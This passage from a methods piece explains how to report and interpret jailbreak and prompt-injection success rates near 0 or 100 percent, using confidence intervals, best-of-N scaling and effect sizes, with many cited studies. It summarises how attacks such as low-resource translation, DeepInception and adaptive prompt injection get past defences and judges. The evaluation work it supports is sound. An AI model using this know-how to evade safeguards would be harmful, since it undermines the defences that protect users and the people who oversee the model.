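It flatters changes from a small base. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *CORTEX*, tested coding agents with and without a layer of software that supervises their actions:

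| Agent | Without supervision | With supervision | Relative reduction (percent) | Rate difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 25 of 59 | 14 of 58 | 43.0 | 18.2 |
| Claude | 2 of 59 | 1 of 60 | 50.8 | 1.7 |

Claude has the larger relative reduction because of a single attack. One more successful attack with supervision would have lowered it from 50.8 to 1.7 percent. Dinu and Zeba warn that these figures are not percentage-point differences and note that the agents did not complete exactly the same cases.

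The ratio isn't symmetric either. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a fall from 80 to 10 percent is a drop of 87.5 percent, but a rise from 10 to 80 percent is an increase of 700 percent. The relative change is undefined when the baseline is 0. The result also depends on whether the researcher counts successful or blocked attacks. Defence A reduces successful attacks by 9 percent, but blocks 5.5 times as many attacks as no defence.

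Ratios are especially uncertain when a defence blocks nearly everything. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that screens prompts before they reach the main model. They estimate that it makes one kind of jailbreaking "500 times or so harder". The smaller of their two screening models missed 2 of 1,000 successful jailbreak prompts, which corresponds to a factor of 500. But the 95 percent interval for the share blocked is 99.28 to 99.98 percent, which allows factors from about 140 to more than 4,000.

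### How high could the rate behind a zero be?

A success rate of 0 in 500 attempts doesn't mean that attacks can never succeed. The most common confidence interval nevertheless suggests just that. It uses the normal approximation, which treats the measured rate as if it followed a bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of attempts. If p̂ is 0 or 1, the square root is 0 and the interval has no width. Just inside the ends, the interval can include impossible values. For 2 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from −0.7 to 4.7 percent.

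Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against this method for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations of 100-question tests, 95 percent intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals were also unreliable. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended past 0 or 100 percent.

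The Wilson interval fixes both problems by calculating the standard error differently. It includes every possible true rate p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error at p instead of at the measured rate. Solving for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. If there are no successes, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²).

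| Condition | Successes (of 500) | Normal approximation (percent) | Wilson (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 490 | 96.8 to 99.2 | 96.4 to 98.9 |
| Defence A | 445 | 86.3 to 91.7 | 86.0 to 91.5 |
| Defence B | 200 | 35.7 to 44.3 | 35.8 to 44.4 |
| Defence C | 5 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| Defence D | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.76 |

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result at or below the measured one would occur 2.5 percent of the time. The lower limit is defined the same way for results at or above the measured one. For 0 successes in 500 attempts, the upper limit solves (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.74 percent. If the attempts are independent, the interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. It is usually somewhat wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues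 prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval.

When no attempts succeed, the rule of three approximates the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the true rate as 3/n. The exact bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For Defence D, the rule gives 3/500, or 0.6 percent. This is lower than the 0.74 percent above because a one-sided bound puts the whole 5 percent in one tail. The rule works well for more than about 30 attempts. Supporting a claim that the true rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

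Very small tests leave the true rate uncertain even when every try has the same outcome. Balassone and colleagues found no successful break-ins in four tries on machines with one type of database weakness, but their Wilson interval extends to 49 percent. For another technique, one success in one try gives an interval from 20.7 to 100 percent. Dinu and Zeba had only two harmless requests to check whether supervision made agents refuse too much. The supervised agents refused neither, which gives an interval from 0 to 66 percent.

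Armstrong and colleagues report Clopper-Pearson intervals beside their results, so readers can tell one perfect score from another. With Claude as the screening model, their defence blocked all 159 original harmful requests, with an interval from 97.71 to 100 percent. It also blocked all 1,045 altered versions that had previously got past leading models, with an interval from 99.65 to 100 percent. The narrower interval is calculated as if all 1,045 prompts were independent, but they are versions of at most 159 requests, so it overstates the evidence about how the defence would handle new requests.

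Korgialas and colleagues use the same kind of bound as a cautious estimate of robustness. Their attack failed on 55.7 percent of the images, and they report a one-sided lower bound of 52.5 percent for the detector's reliability under attack.

### An interval for the difference

The usual interval for a rate difference inherits the flaw of the normal approximation. Its standard error is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), which is 0 when both rates are at the ends of the scale. A method that Newcombe published in 1998 uses the two Wilson intervals instead. If these run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the limits for the difference are

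lower = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

For example, the lower limit for Defence A combines the distance from 98 down to 96.4 percent with the distance from 89 up to 91.5 percent.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95 percent interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence and A | 9 | 6.0 to 12.2 |
| No defence and B | 58 | 53.3 to 62.3 |
| No defence and C | 97 | 94.9 to 98.1 |
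| No defence and D | 98 | 96.2 to 98.9 |
| 500 of 500 and 0 of 500 | 100 | 98.9 to 100 |
| 0 of 500 and 0 of 500 | 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 |

In the last two rows, d is undefined and delta is exactly 1 or 0. The interval shows how precisely the test measured the gap in each row. Based on the interval in the last row, any true difference is probably less than a percentage point.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for comparisons in small tests. It first assumes that every true rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the true rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. A program draws a few thousand pairs of rates from the two distributions, calculates the difference for each pair and takes the middle 95 percent. The same draws give an interval for the odds ratio. That interval is always finite, but for Defence D the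 starting assumption has the same role as the half-count correction, so a different assumption could change the upper limit greatly.

### The runs behind the rate

None of these measures accounts for how much the results vary between runs. If Defence B had let through exactly 40 attacks in every run, the rate difference, h, odds ratio, ratio of rates and the intervals above would all be unchanged.

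Those intervals are far too narrow for B, as with delta over attempts. The average of B's 500 attempts has about the same variance as the average of only 15 independent ones.

The same problem affects the study by Balassone and colleagues. Each team's attack and defence results are paired, and both teams in a match face the same machine. The researchers treated all the results as independent and called this the more cautious choice. Their interval for the difference between attack and defence runs from −45.5 to −6.7 points. Calculating one difference for each of the 23 matches from their published results gives a wider interval, about −49 to −3 points, so treating the results as independent was less cautious.

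Korgialas and colleagues handle repeated runs more carefully. They ran each attack with three seeds and counted an image as a success if the attack worked in at least two. Each image then counts once, so the Wilson interval uses 713 observations instead of 2,139. They report the standard deviation between seeds separately, and it is at most 1.2 points for their own attack. If the earlier attack varied no more than that, d over runs would be at least 3.9 for the 4.7-point difference. However, the majority vote can give a different success rate from the average of the runs. If an attack works on an image 10 percent of the time, that image would count as a success only 2.8 percent of the time.

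Overall rates can also hide changes in the results for individual prompts. Ackerman and colleagues measured how harmless rewording affected language models' answers. On a test of recognising abusive statements, the accuracy of one model, Granite-Instruct, fell only from 60 to 59 percent. The average h per question, divided by π so that it runs from −1 to 1, was −0.01. The average absolute value was larger, at 0.10, because rewording made some answers right and others wrong, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the signed average.

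Defence D's measured results did not vary, so the upper bound depends on which observations count as independent. If all 500 attempts are independent, the one-sided bound is 0.6 percent. If the attempts came from 100 prompts and each prompt always gave the same result, the bound would be 3 percent. There are only five observations for estimating the chance that D fails badly in a whole run, and solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 45 percent.

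## When the test itself produces the 0 or 100 percent

Every upper bound for Defence D assumes that the test would have recorded a success if the defence had a weakness, which isn't always true. The scoring rule, the number of tries and the choice of attacks can each push a success rate to 0 or 100 percent. If two systems both score 100 percent for one of these reasons, no effect size can show that one is much easier to attack, because the difference isn't in the data.

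### The scoring rule

In their October 2026 study of eight attacks on three open-weight models (which anyone can download), Nguyen and colleagues scored responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. A language model checks whether the response refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is.

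The three rules' results differed most for attacks that translate requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for training models. Each rate below is based on 50 requests to each of the three models.

| Scoring rule | Translated requests (percent) | Unchanged requests (percent) | Rate difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0 | 12.7 | 83.3 |
| Trained classifier | 62.7 | 1.3 | 61.3 |
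| Model judge | 2.7 | 8.0 | −5.3 |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by keyword matching and the least successful by the model judge. By the model judge, it did worse than sending the requests unchanged, even though it had four chances per request instead of one. Delta over requests is 0.83 with keyword matching and −0.05 with the model judge. A likely reason for the difference is that many responses only translated the request back into English, including 31 of the 50 final responses from Vicuna, one of the three models. Such a response contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a success.

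The classifier also produced a floor, finding no successes in 150 cases for an attack called DeepInception, while the model judge found 56. This doesn't prove the classifier wrong, because nobody had checked the model judge against human labels in this setting.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors change the success rate. If the true rate is α, and the judge correctly recognises a share t of successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the expected reported rate is

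tα + f(1 − α)

When the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

reported difference = (t − f) × true difference

A judge shrinks every difference to almost nothing if it accepts almost everything, which puts t and f both close to 1, or rejects almost everything, which puts both close to 0.

A judge can also make equal success rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if, for instance, t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 on the first system, and t is 0.9 and f is 0.3 on the second.

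### How many tries

Suppose one try succeeds with probability p. The probability that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to two systems, one four times as easy to break per try as the other.

| Tries per goal | p = 0.05 (percent) | p = 0.20 (percent) | Gap (points) | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 0.48 |
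| 10 | 40.1 | 89.3 | 49.1 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

As the number of tries grows, the gap widens to about 50 points at nine tries and then almost disappears. The difference goes from small to large to negligible by the customary labels for h, although neither system has changed. With 100 tries at each of 50 goals, both systems would score exactly 100 percent in about 74 percent of tests.

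Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 with no attack. With one response per request, it scored 0 percent under all three scoring rules. When they sampled 100 responses to each of the same 50 unchanged requests, the share of requests with at least one success was 100 percent by keyword matching, 80 percent by the classifier and 50 percent by the model judge. One of the researchers read the responses and put the share at about 42 percent, which they call an informal estimate.

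Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of failed responses and its errors are independent, it will report a success for 39.5 percent of goals after 50 tries each, even if every try failed.

When some goals are harder than others, the formula overstates how quickly success rates approach 100 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. With p fixed at 0.047, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

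To allow for this, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each goal its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β (this α is not the true rate above). For large N, the share of goals that survive N tries is then approximately

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This falls much more slowly than (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of their simulations α is 0.4 and β is 4, so a single try succeeds 9 percent of the time on average. Reaching 99 percent of goals would take about 370,000 tries per goal. If every goal had the same 9 percent chance, it would take 49.

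Because attacks' success rates rise at different speeds with more tries, the number of tries can decide which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another with a single try but more successful with 15. In the October study's original settings, an attack based on rewriting got up to 25 responses per goal and DeepInception got one. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack succeeded 64 percent of the time and DeepInception 32 percent. When the researchers gave both attacks five responses, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16 percent and DeepInception's rose to 66 percent. The change also left the rewriting attack with one line of search instead of five, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal.

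### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make success rates comparable. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the rates must be valid measurements of those probabilities.

The first condition fails in a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported attack success rates of 89 percent for their method and 31 percent for a rival. Their method had 392 responses per prompt, while the rival had one, generated after its search finished. With 392 independent tries, even a 1 percent chance of success per response gives at least one success 98 percent of the time.

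Huang and colleagues had varied the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings. A single response succeeded about 20 percent of the time under almost every setting. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily as the settings made word choice more random.

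This is possible because sets of prompts with very different success probabilities can have the same average. If 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and 80 never do, the success rate is 20 percent with one try and still 20 percent with 49. If all 100 prompts succeed a fifth of the time, the rate is 20 percent with one try and over 99.99 percent with 49. More randomness raised many prompts' probabilities from almost 0, which hardly changed the average with one try but greatly changed the success rate with 49.

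They also asked Llama 2 a set of 160 unmodified prompts 50 times each, with very random sampling. At least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the prompts. In an earlier evaluation with about the same number of tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88 percent, and most stayed below 60. The two evaluations used different judges, and very random sampling often produces incoherent text that a judge may misread, so 83 percent could be too high. Even so, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50.

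The prompts can also cause saturation. In that earlier evaluation, 80 to 94 percent of unmodified prompts in some categories counted as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many of the prompts were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A good model should answer such prompts, so a high success rate on them isn't a sign of weakness.

### Attacks that are too weak

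A defence that holds the attack success rate to 0 percent on a fixed set of attacks may do much worse against others. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) tested three defences against prompt injections, which are attempts to slip an attacker's instructions into a model's input. They report complete success across 400 evaluations, but a defence was switched on in only half of them.

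| Defence | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Agent that screens inputs | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Agent that checks outputs | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The floor is therefore 0 of 200, and all three defences tie. Hossain and colleagues conclude that thorough detection matters more than a sophisticated design, but a test on which every defence scores zero can't show whether the designs differ. The test was also easy, since 145 of the 200 attempts failed even with no defence. The filter relied on patterns from the same 55 attacks that the researchers tested it on, so its zero is weak evidence about any other attack.

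Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attackers, who change their approach to suit the defence. They also state that ordinary requests still worked but give no figures, which matter because a system that refused everything would also have scored 0.

Adaptive attacks often raise success rates considerably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences and achieved success rates above 90 percent against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller increase. On one model, the highest success rate against each defence, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones.

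Stronger attacks can also reverse a ranking. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), fixed attacks on one type of agent succeeded 15.9 percent of the time against a defence called SnapGuard and 70.4 percent against one called DeAction. Adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6 percent of the time against SnapGuard and 74.1 percent against DeAction. Any effect size computed from the fixed attacks would have strongly favoured SnapGuard.

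Repeating the same weak attacks more times doesn't solve the problem. Willison (2026) writes that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach will also fail. By the rule of three, 0 successes in 6,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.05 percent on the success rate, but that bound applies only to attempts like those 6,000.

### Graded scores, several budgets and harder tests

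A graded score records how far an attack got. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports one, the AgentHarm score, alongside the success rate. This score depends on how many handwritten checks an agent's actions satisfy, such as using the right tools in the right order. The drawback is that somebody has to write a grading function for every task.

By contrast, *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) turns graded measurements into successes and failures. An attack meant to waste computing resources counts as successful if a request uses more than five times the normal amount, so attacks that use six times and sixty times the normal amount both score 1. The paper also tries other cutoffs, but keeping the original amounts would preserve the full difference between such attacks.

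Graded scores don't help much if nearly all of them fall at the ends of the scale. Nguyen and colleagues used a model judge that gave scores from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0.5 as a success. In all 27 combinations of model and attack (or no attack), the average score was within about 5 percentage points of the success rate. For one attack on Vicuna, both were 100 percent.

Another remedy is to report success rates at several limits on the number of tries. VentureBeat reported that in graphical-interface tests of Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts raised the success rate from 17.8 to 78.6 percent without safeguards. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. This approach takes many more queries, though a model can predict some of the results at higher limits. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per goal to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error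 of less than 2 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

Harder tests can separate systems that all score near zero. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0 percent across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, so a better model could not score lower. In a more general test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

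Tests also need updating as new models and attacks appear. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, so no model was at 0. The researchers plan to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios. Each round costs money (the prizes came to $40,000), and new scenarios make it hard to compare rates between rounds. The participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the rates partly reflect where the most skilled people spent their time.

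Many attacks have adjustable settings, and a single success rate may come from an unusually good or bad choice. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 variants of one attack on 100 prompts:

| Model | Worst variant (percent) | Mean (percent) | Best variant (percent) | Prompts that at least one variant broke (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
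| Mistral-7B | 0 | 15.9 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 7.1 | 52 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 2.7 | 17 | 43 |

All three models score 0 with the worst variant, but they differ in the other columns. The full set took 3,600 responses per model, and attacks with more settings would need far more. The mean also depends on which variants the researchers include, and adding 36 useless ones would halve it.

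### Counting tries until success

Even if attackers eventually break every system, the effort they need can differ. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but needed 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a similar increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Expert hours are expensive, so such comparisons usually rest on very few observations, and it is cheaper to count automated tries instead.

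Suppose two systems, E and F, each face the same five attack goals, with up to 100 tries per goal. These invented numbers are the tries needed for the first success:

- E: 1, 2, 4, 6, 12
- F: 3, 8, 14, 25, 50

Both systems have a success rate of 100 percent, so on yes-or-no outcomes delta is 0 and d is undefined. The number of tries does differ, with means of 5 for E and 20 for F. The pooled standard deviation is √((76 + 1,394)/8), or 13.6 tries, so d is 15/13.6, or 1.1. F needs more tries in 21 of the 25 pairs and fewer in 4, so delta is 0.68.

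These statistics also behave better than they do with saturated rates. Suppose tries are independent and every goal on a system is equally hard. The number of tries then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. When p is small the spread is almost as large as the mean, so d can't explode. In fact, its true value can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. Delta is

(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

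where p₁ belongs to the system that is easier to break. For small probabilities, both depend almost entirely on the ratio of p₁ to p₂:

| Ratio of p₁ to p₂ | d | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.98 |

A defence that halves the chance of success per try therefore has a delta of about 0.33, whether the chance falls from 2 to 1 percent or from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Delta still differs little between one very large improvement and another.

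If the budget is only 20 tries, the last two goals on F remain unfinished. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the researcher knows only that success would take more than 20 tries. Dropping them makes F look weaker than it is, and recording them as 20 understates its mean:

| Treatment of the two unfinished goals | Gap in means (tries) | d | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to 100 tries | 15 | 1.11 | 0.68 |
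| Record as 20 | 8 | 1.31 | 0.68 |
| Drop | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Recording them as 20 roughly halves the difference between the means but raises Cohen's d, because it also removes most of the spread. Cliff's delta stays the same because the order of every pair is still known, as with the runs that Erdem's command limit cut short.

Talokar and colleagues treat this as a problem in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies time until an event. They plot the share of goals achieved after each try, then add up the shares and call the sum restricted mean jailbreak discovery. A higher value means attacks succeed sooner. With a budget of 20, it is 16.0 for E and 7.6 for F. The measure requires no guess about the unfinished goals. They propose it for systems with similar final success rates.

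An average over a limited budget of tries is also safer when goals vary greatly in difficulty. Feng and colleagues found that α is often below 1 for common attacks. When it is, their model gives an infinite average number of tries until success, because a few goals are almost impossible. The gap in means, and therefore d, would depend mostly on when the researcher stopped.

Stopping after the first success saves queries on easy goals, but the researcher has to record the order of the tries, and one false positive from the judge can end a search too soon. A very small budget also produces ties again. With five tries per goal, neither search would succeed in 8 of the 25 pairs in the example, and counting those pairs as ties lowers delta to 0.44. If no attack succeeds on either system within the budget, every pair is a tie and delta is 0 again. The test then needs more tries or stronger attacks.

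## How to report the two together

*When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) reports both Cohen's d and Cliff's delta for a percentage that ended up near 100, though it measured communication rather than attack success. Small teams of language-model agents wrote software together, and in some teams the agents had instructions to be unkind, uncooperative and distrustful. The researchers sorted what the agents wrote into questions, disagreements, suggestions and acknowledgements, and calculated the percentage that were not acknowledgements.

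| Model | Ordinary teams (percent) | Disagreeable teams (percent) | Gap (points) | d (95 percent interval) | Delta | Gap with another way of counting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 93.4 | 49.1 | −12.39 (−18.51 to −10.38) | −1.00 | 18 |
| Grok-3 | 44.0 | 93.0 | 49.0 | −6.92 (−12.74 to −5.36) | −1.00 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67.9 | 94.9 | 27.0 | −1.86 (−3.69 to −1.01) | −0.78 | 18 |
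| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77 | 93 | 16 | −1.17 (−2.58 to −0.38) | −0.43 | 18 |

The effect sizes are negative because the ordinary teams come first.

Keluskar and colleagues acknowledge that low variation makes d extreme. For GPT-4o, the two standard deviations were 0.042 and 0.037, about 4 percentage points each. They still argue that the value is "not a computational artifact" and that the instructions changed communication "categorically". They also calculated Glass's delta, which is −11.58 for GPT-4o, and conclude that all three measures agree.

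The means alone show that the change is big, since a rise from 44 to 93 percent would be big whatever the standard deviation. Cohen's d compares the change with the variation between runs, which makes GPT-4o's change look almost twice as large as Grok's, although the two gaps differ by a tenth of a percentage point. The d values imply a pooled standard deviation of about 7 points for Grok and about 4 for GPT-4o. Cliff's delta shows that the groups didn't overlap, but this is also true of Defence A, which has a nine-point gap, so it can't show that a change is categorical. The agreement between d and Glass's delta is also weak evidence, because both divide the same gap by nearly the same number.

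The last column of the table matters more than the choice of effect size. Keluskar and colleagues also tried counting each segment of text once, however many kinds of act it contained. All four models then changed by 15 to 18 points, and GPT-4o and Grok no longer stood out. They attribute the discrepancy to a ceiling, since their main measure levels off near 93 percent in disagreeable teams. The counting method affects the size of the change but not its direction.

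The two statistics together are more informative for Claude. A delta of −0.43 means that a random disagreeable team would score higher than a random ordinary one about 72 percent of the time. If both groups' scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a d of −1.17 would correspond to a delta of about −0.59. The mismatch suggests that the scores didn't follow this pattern. Glass's delta of −0.88 supports this, because it implies that the ordinary teams' scores varied more than the disagreeable teams' scores. A mismatch like this is a reason to look at the individual runs.

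Even when d is −12 on one measure, the groups may differ little on another. GPT-4o's disagreeable teams completed an average of 9.5 project milestones and its ordinary teams 10.9, but the difference was not significant.

For a second task, in which two agents haggled over a price, Keluskar and colleagues reported only rates and intervals, which suits yes-or-no results better. GPT-4o's agents reached a deal in 37 percent of 100 negotiations normally (interval 28 to 47) and in 1 percent when disagreeable (0 to 5). Disagreeable DeepSeek and Claude agents each reached 0 deals in 100 negotiations, but the paper gives an interval of 0 to 4 percent for DeepSeek and 0 to 0 for Claude. The DeepSeek interval matches the Wilson method. The Claude interval has zero width, as a normal approximation or a bootstrap would give, and should also be 0 to 4.

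### What to put first

Researchers disagree about which effect size to report first. The protocol in *The Dice Roll Method* makes Cliff's delta the primary one. An earlier version used t-tests and Cohen's d, but the revision dropped them because the outcome, the number of brands a model recommends, is a count that can't fall below zero and is often skewed. Delta is a sensible replacement for such data, but it would be a poor choice to report first for the four defences, because every comparison would have a delta of 1 and the protocol's bootstrap method couldn't calculate an interval for it.

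In the protocol's power simulations, a Mann-Whitney test with five runs per condition reached significance only 15 to 19 percent of the time when the true delta was 0.474, the threshold for a "large" effect. Reaching significance 80 percent of the time took 15 to 25 runs per condition. A non-significant delta from five runs is therefore weak evidence that two systems are alike.

Nadaf reports effect sizes for every main comparison but bases the conclusions on permutation tests and, where size matters, on a threshold in the original units set before the experiment. For example, Nadaf trained one model on four kinds of bad advice at once and compared it with a mechanical sum of four separately trained updates. Joint training made misaligned answers more likely by 12.6 nats (a unit of log-probability), with a p-value of 0.0001 and a Cliff's delta of 0.84. That delta is well within the "large"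 band, but the 12.6-nat increase was only about a quarter of the 47.3 nats that Nadaf had set as the threshold for a substantial difference.

Delta can also rank improvements by size in the wrong order. Two of the conditions Nadaf tested scored 33.6 and 28.1 points higher on alignment than a misaligned model, with deltas of 0.83 and 0.95 respectively. The smaller improvement had the larger delta because its scores overlapped less with the misaligned model's.

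Krishnamachari recommends a fixed order for any main result, illustrated with a comparison of two ways of scheduling computer jobs:

1. the difference in natural units (70 milliseconds less delay)
2. the relative difference, if it helps (a 62 percent reduction)
3. an interval for the difference (45 to 95 milliseconds)
4. the conditions in which the result holds (a stated load and mix of job sizes)
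5. the test result

Someone who reads only the first three items still learns how big the effect is. Standardized effect sizes are mainly useful for comparing studies that measured in different units, and attack success rates already share a unit.

For saturated rates, it works best to report the difference in percentage points first, with delta and d after it as supporting detail that no conclusion depends on. The difference stays meaningful when d becomes huge and delta reaches its maximum of 1, and readers can understand it without knowing the spread. Berlenko and Krinkin similarly print the raw difference next to every d in their robot-mapping study. They also suggest counting how many runs favour the same method, which they consider more intuitive than d. The count is easy to understand, but it has the same ceiling as delta, since a method can win 15 runs out of 15 by any margin.

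### When to leave d out

If neither group's results vary, d is undefined, and researchers have good reason to leave it out. When attacks succeeded in every attempt on one system and in none on the other, a standardized difference would add nothing to those two rates.

When a value is undefined, it is better to keep the entry and write "undefined", followed by the reason. If the entry is missing, readers can't tell whether the value was undefined or the researcher preferred not to show it.

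The harder case is a d that exists but has an unreliable denominator. Nadaf's rule for ratios can be adapted to this case. A ratio is very unstable if its denominator might be zero, and readers can't tell this from the ratio alone. Nadaf resamples the data to compute an interval for the denominator, and prints the ratio only if that interval excludes zero. Otherwise, the paper describes the reference as unusable. It prints the denominator alongside any ratio it reports.

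Nadaf's rule applies directly to relative reductions in attack success. For example, Dinu and Zeba report a 50.8 percent reduction for Claude, from a baseline of only 2 successes in 59 cases. About 13 percent of resamples of those cases contain no successes, so the 95 percent interval for the baseline includes zero. A report that followed the rule would therefore omit the 50.8 percent.

Cohen's d divides by a combination of two standard deviations, so it makes sense to check each group separately. This means drawing five runs with replacement from a group, calculating their standard deviation, and repeating this many times. If more than 2.5 percent of the resamples have no spread, the interval for that group's standard deviation includes zero, and d should not be reported.

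- No defence, A and B: each group has five different values, so all five draws are the same in only 0.16 percent of resamples. The values of d for A and B can be printed.
- C (0, 0, 1, 2, 2): the draws are all the same in 2.1 percent of resamples, so d only just passes.
- D (0 in every run): no resample has any spread, so its d of 87.7 is withheld.
- Any group of three runs: the draws are all the same at least 11 percent of the time, so d is always withheld.

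Three runs give a very poor estimate of the spread, so the result for three runs is reasonable, though it may seem harsh. That result would rule out the d of 282 calculated earlier from Lee and colleagues' results.

The cutoff in this version of the rule is arbitrary, and C is very close to it. If two attacks instead of one had got through in C's middle run, 8.8 percent of resamples would have had no spread and C's d would have been withheld. The rule also catches denominators that might be zero but not ones that are just small, so C's d of 73 passes. The exact method that Berlenko and Krinkin used to check their intervals would give that d an interval of about 38 to 109. Because of these two weaknesses, researchers should print the standard deviations whether or not they print d, so that readers can calculate any value that was withheld.

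### A procedure

These steps follow Krishnamachari's order, adapted for rates near 0 or 100 percent.

1. **Counts for every run.** Give the number of successes and attempts in each run, and say what changed between runs (the random seed, the prompts or the trained model). Krishnamachari suggests plotting individual values when there are 20 or fewer, and with five runs they fit in a table. State how many runs you excluded and why.

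2. **Rates and the rate difference.** Give both success rates and the difference in percentage points, with an interval that matches the unit of analysis. For fewer than about eight runs, Krishnamachari prefers an interval based on the t distribution to a bootstrap. Welch's version suits defences because it lets the groups have different spreads. If neither group varies, it has no width, and Newcombe's interval for two proportions is the better choice.

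3. **Delta, with the group sizes.** Say whether separation is complete, and give the number of tied pairs if there are any. If delta is 1 or −1, don't print a bootstrap interval, because it will have no width.

4. **Cohen's d, with both standard deviations.** State the unit of analysis and the number of attempts per run. If d is undefined or withheld, say so and give the reason.

5. **The test result.** Give the exact p-value and name the test.

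For the third step, there is a simple formula that gives a lower limit for delta under complete separation. Feng and Cliff (2004), in *Monte Carlo Evaluation of Ordinal d with Improved Confidence Interval*, start from the largest variance that an estimate of delta can have, which is (1 − δ²)/n, where δ is the true delta and n is the size of the smaller group. This worst case occurs when the values in one group form two clumps and all the values in the other group fall between them. The lower limit is the δ that lies exactly z standard errors below the observed value of 1:

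(1 − δ)² = z² × (1 − δ²)/n

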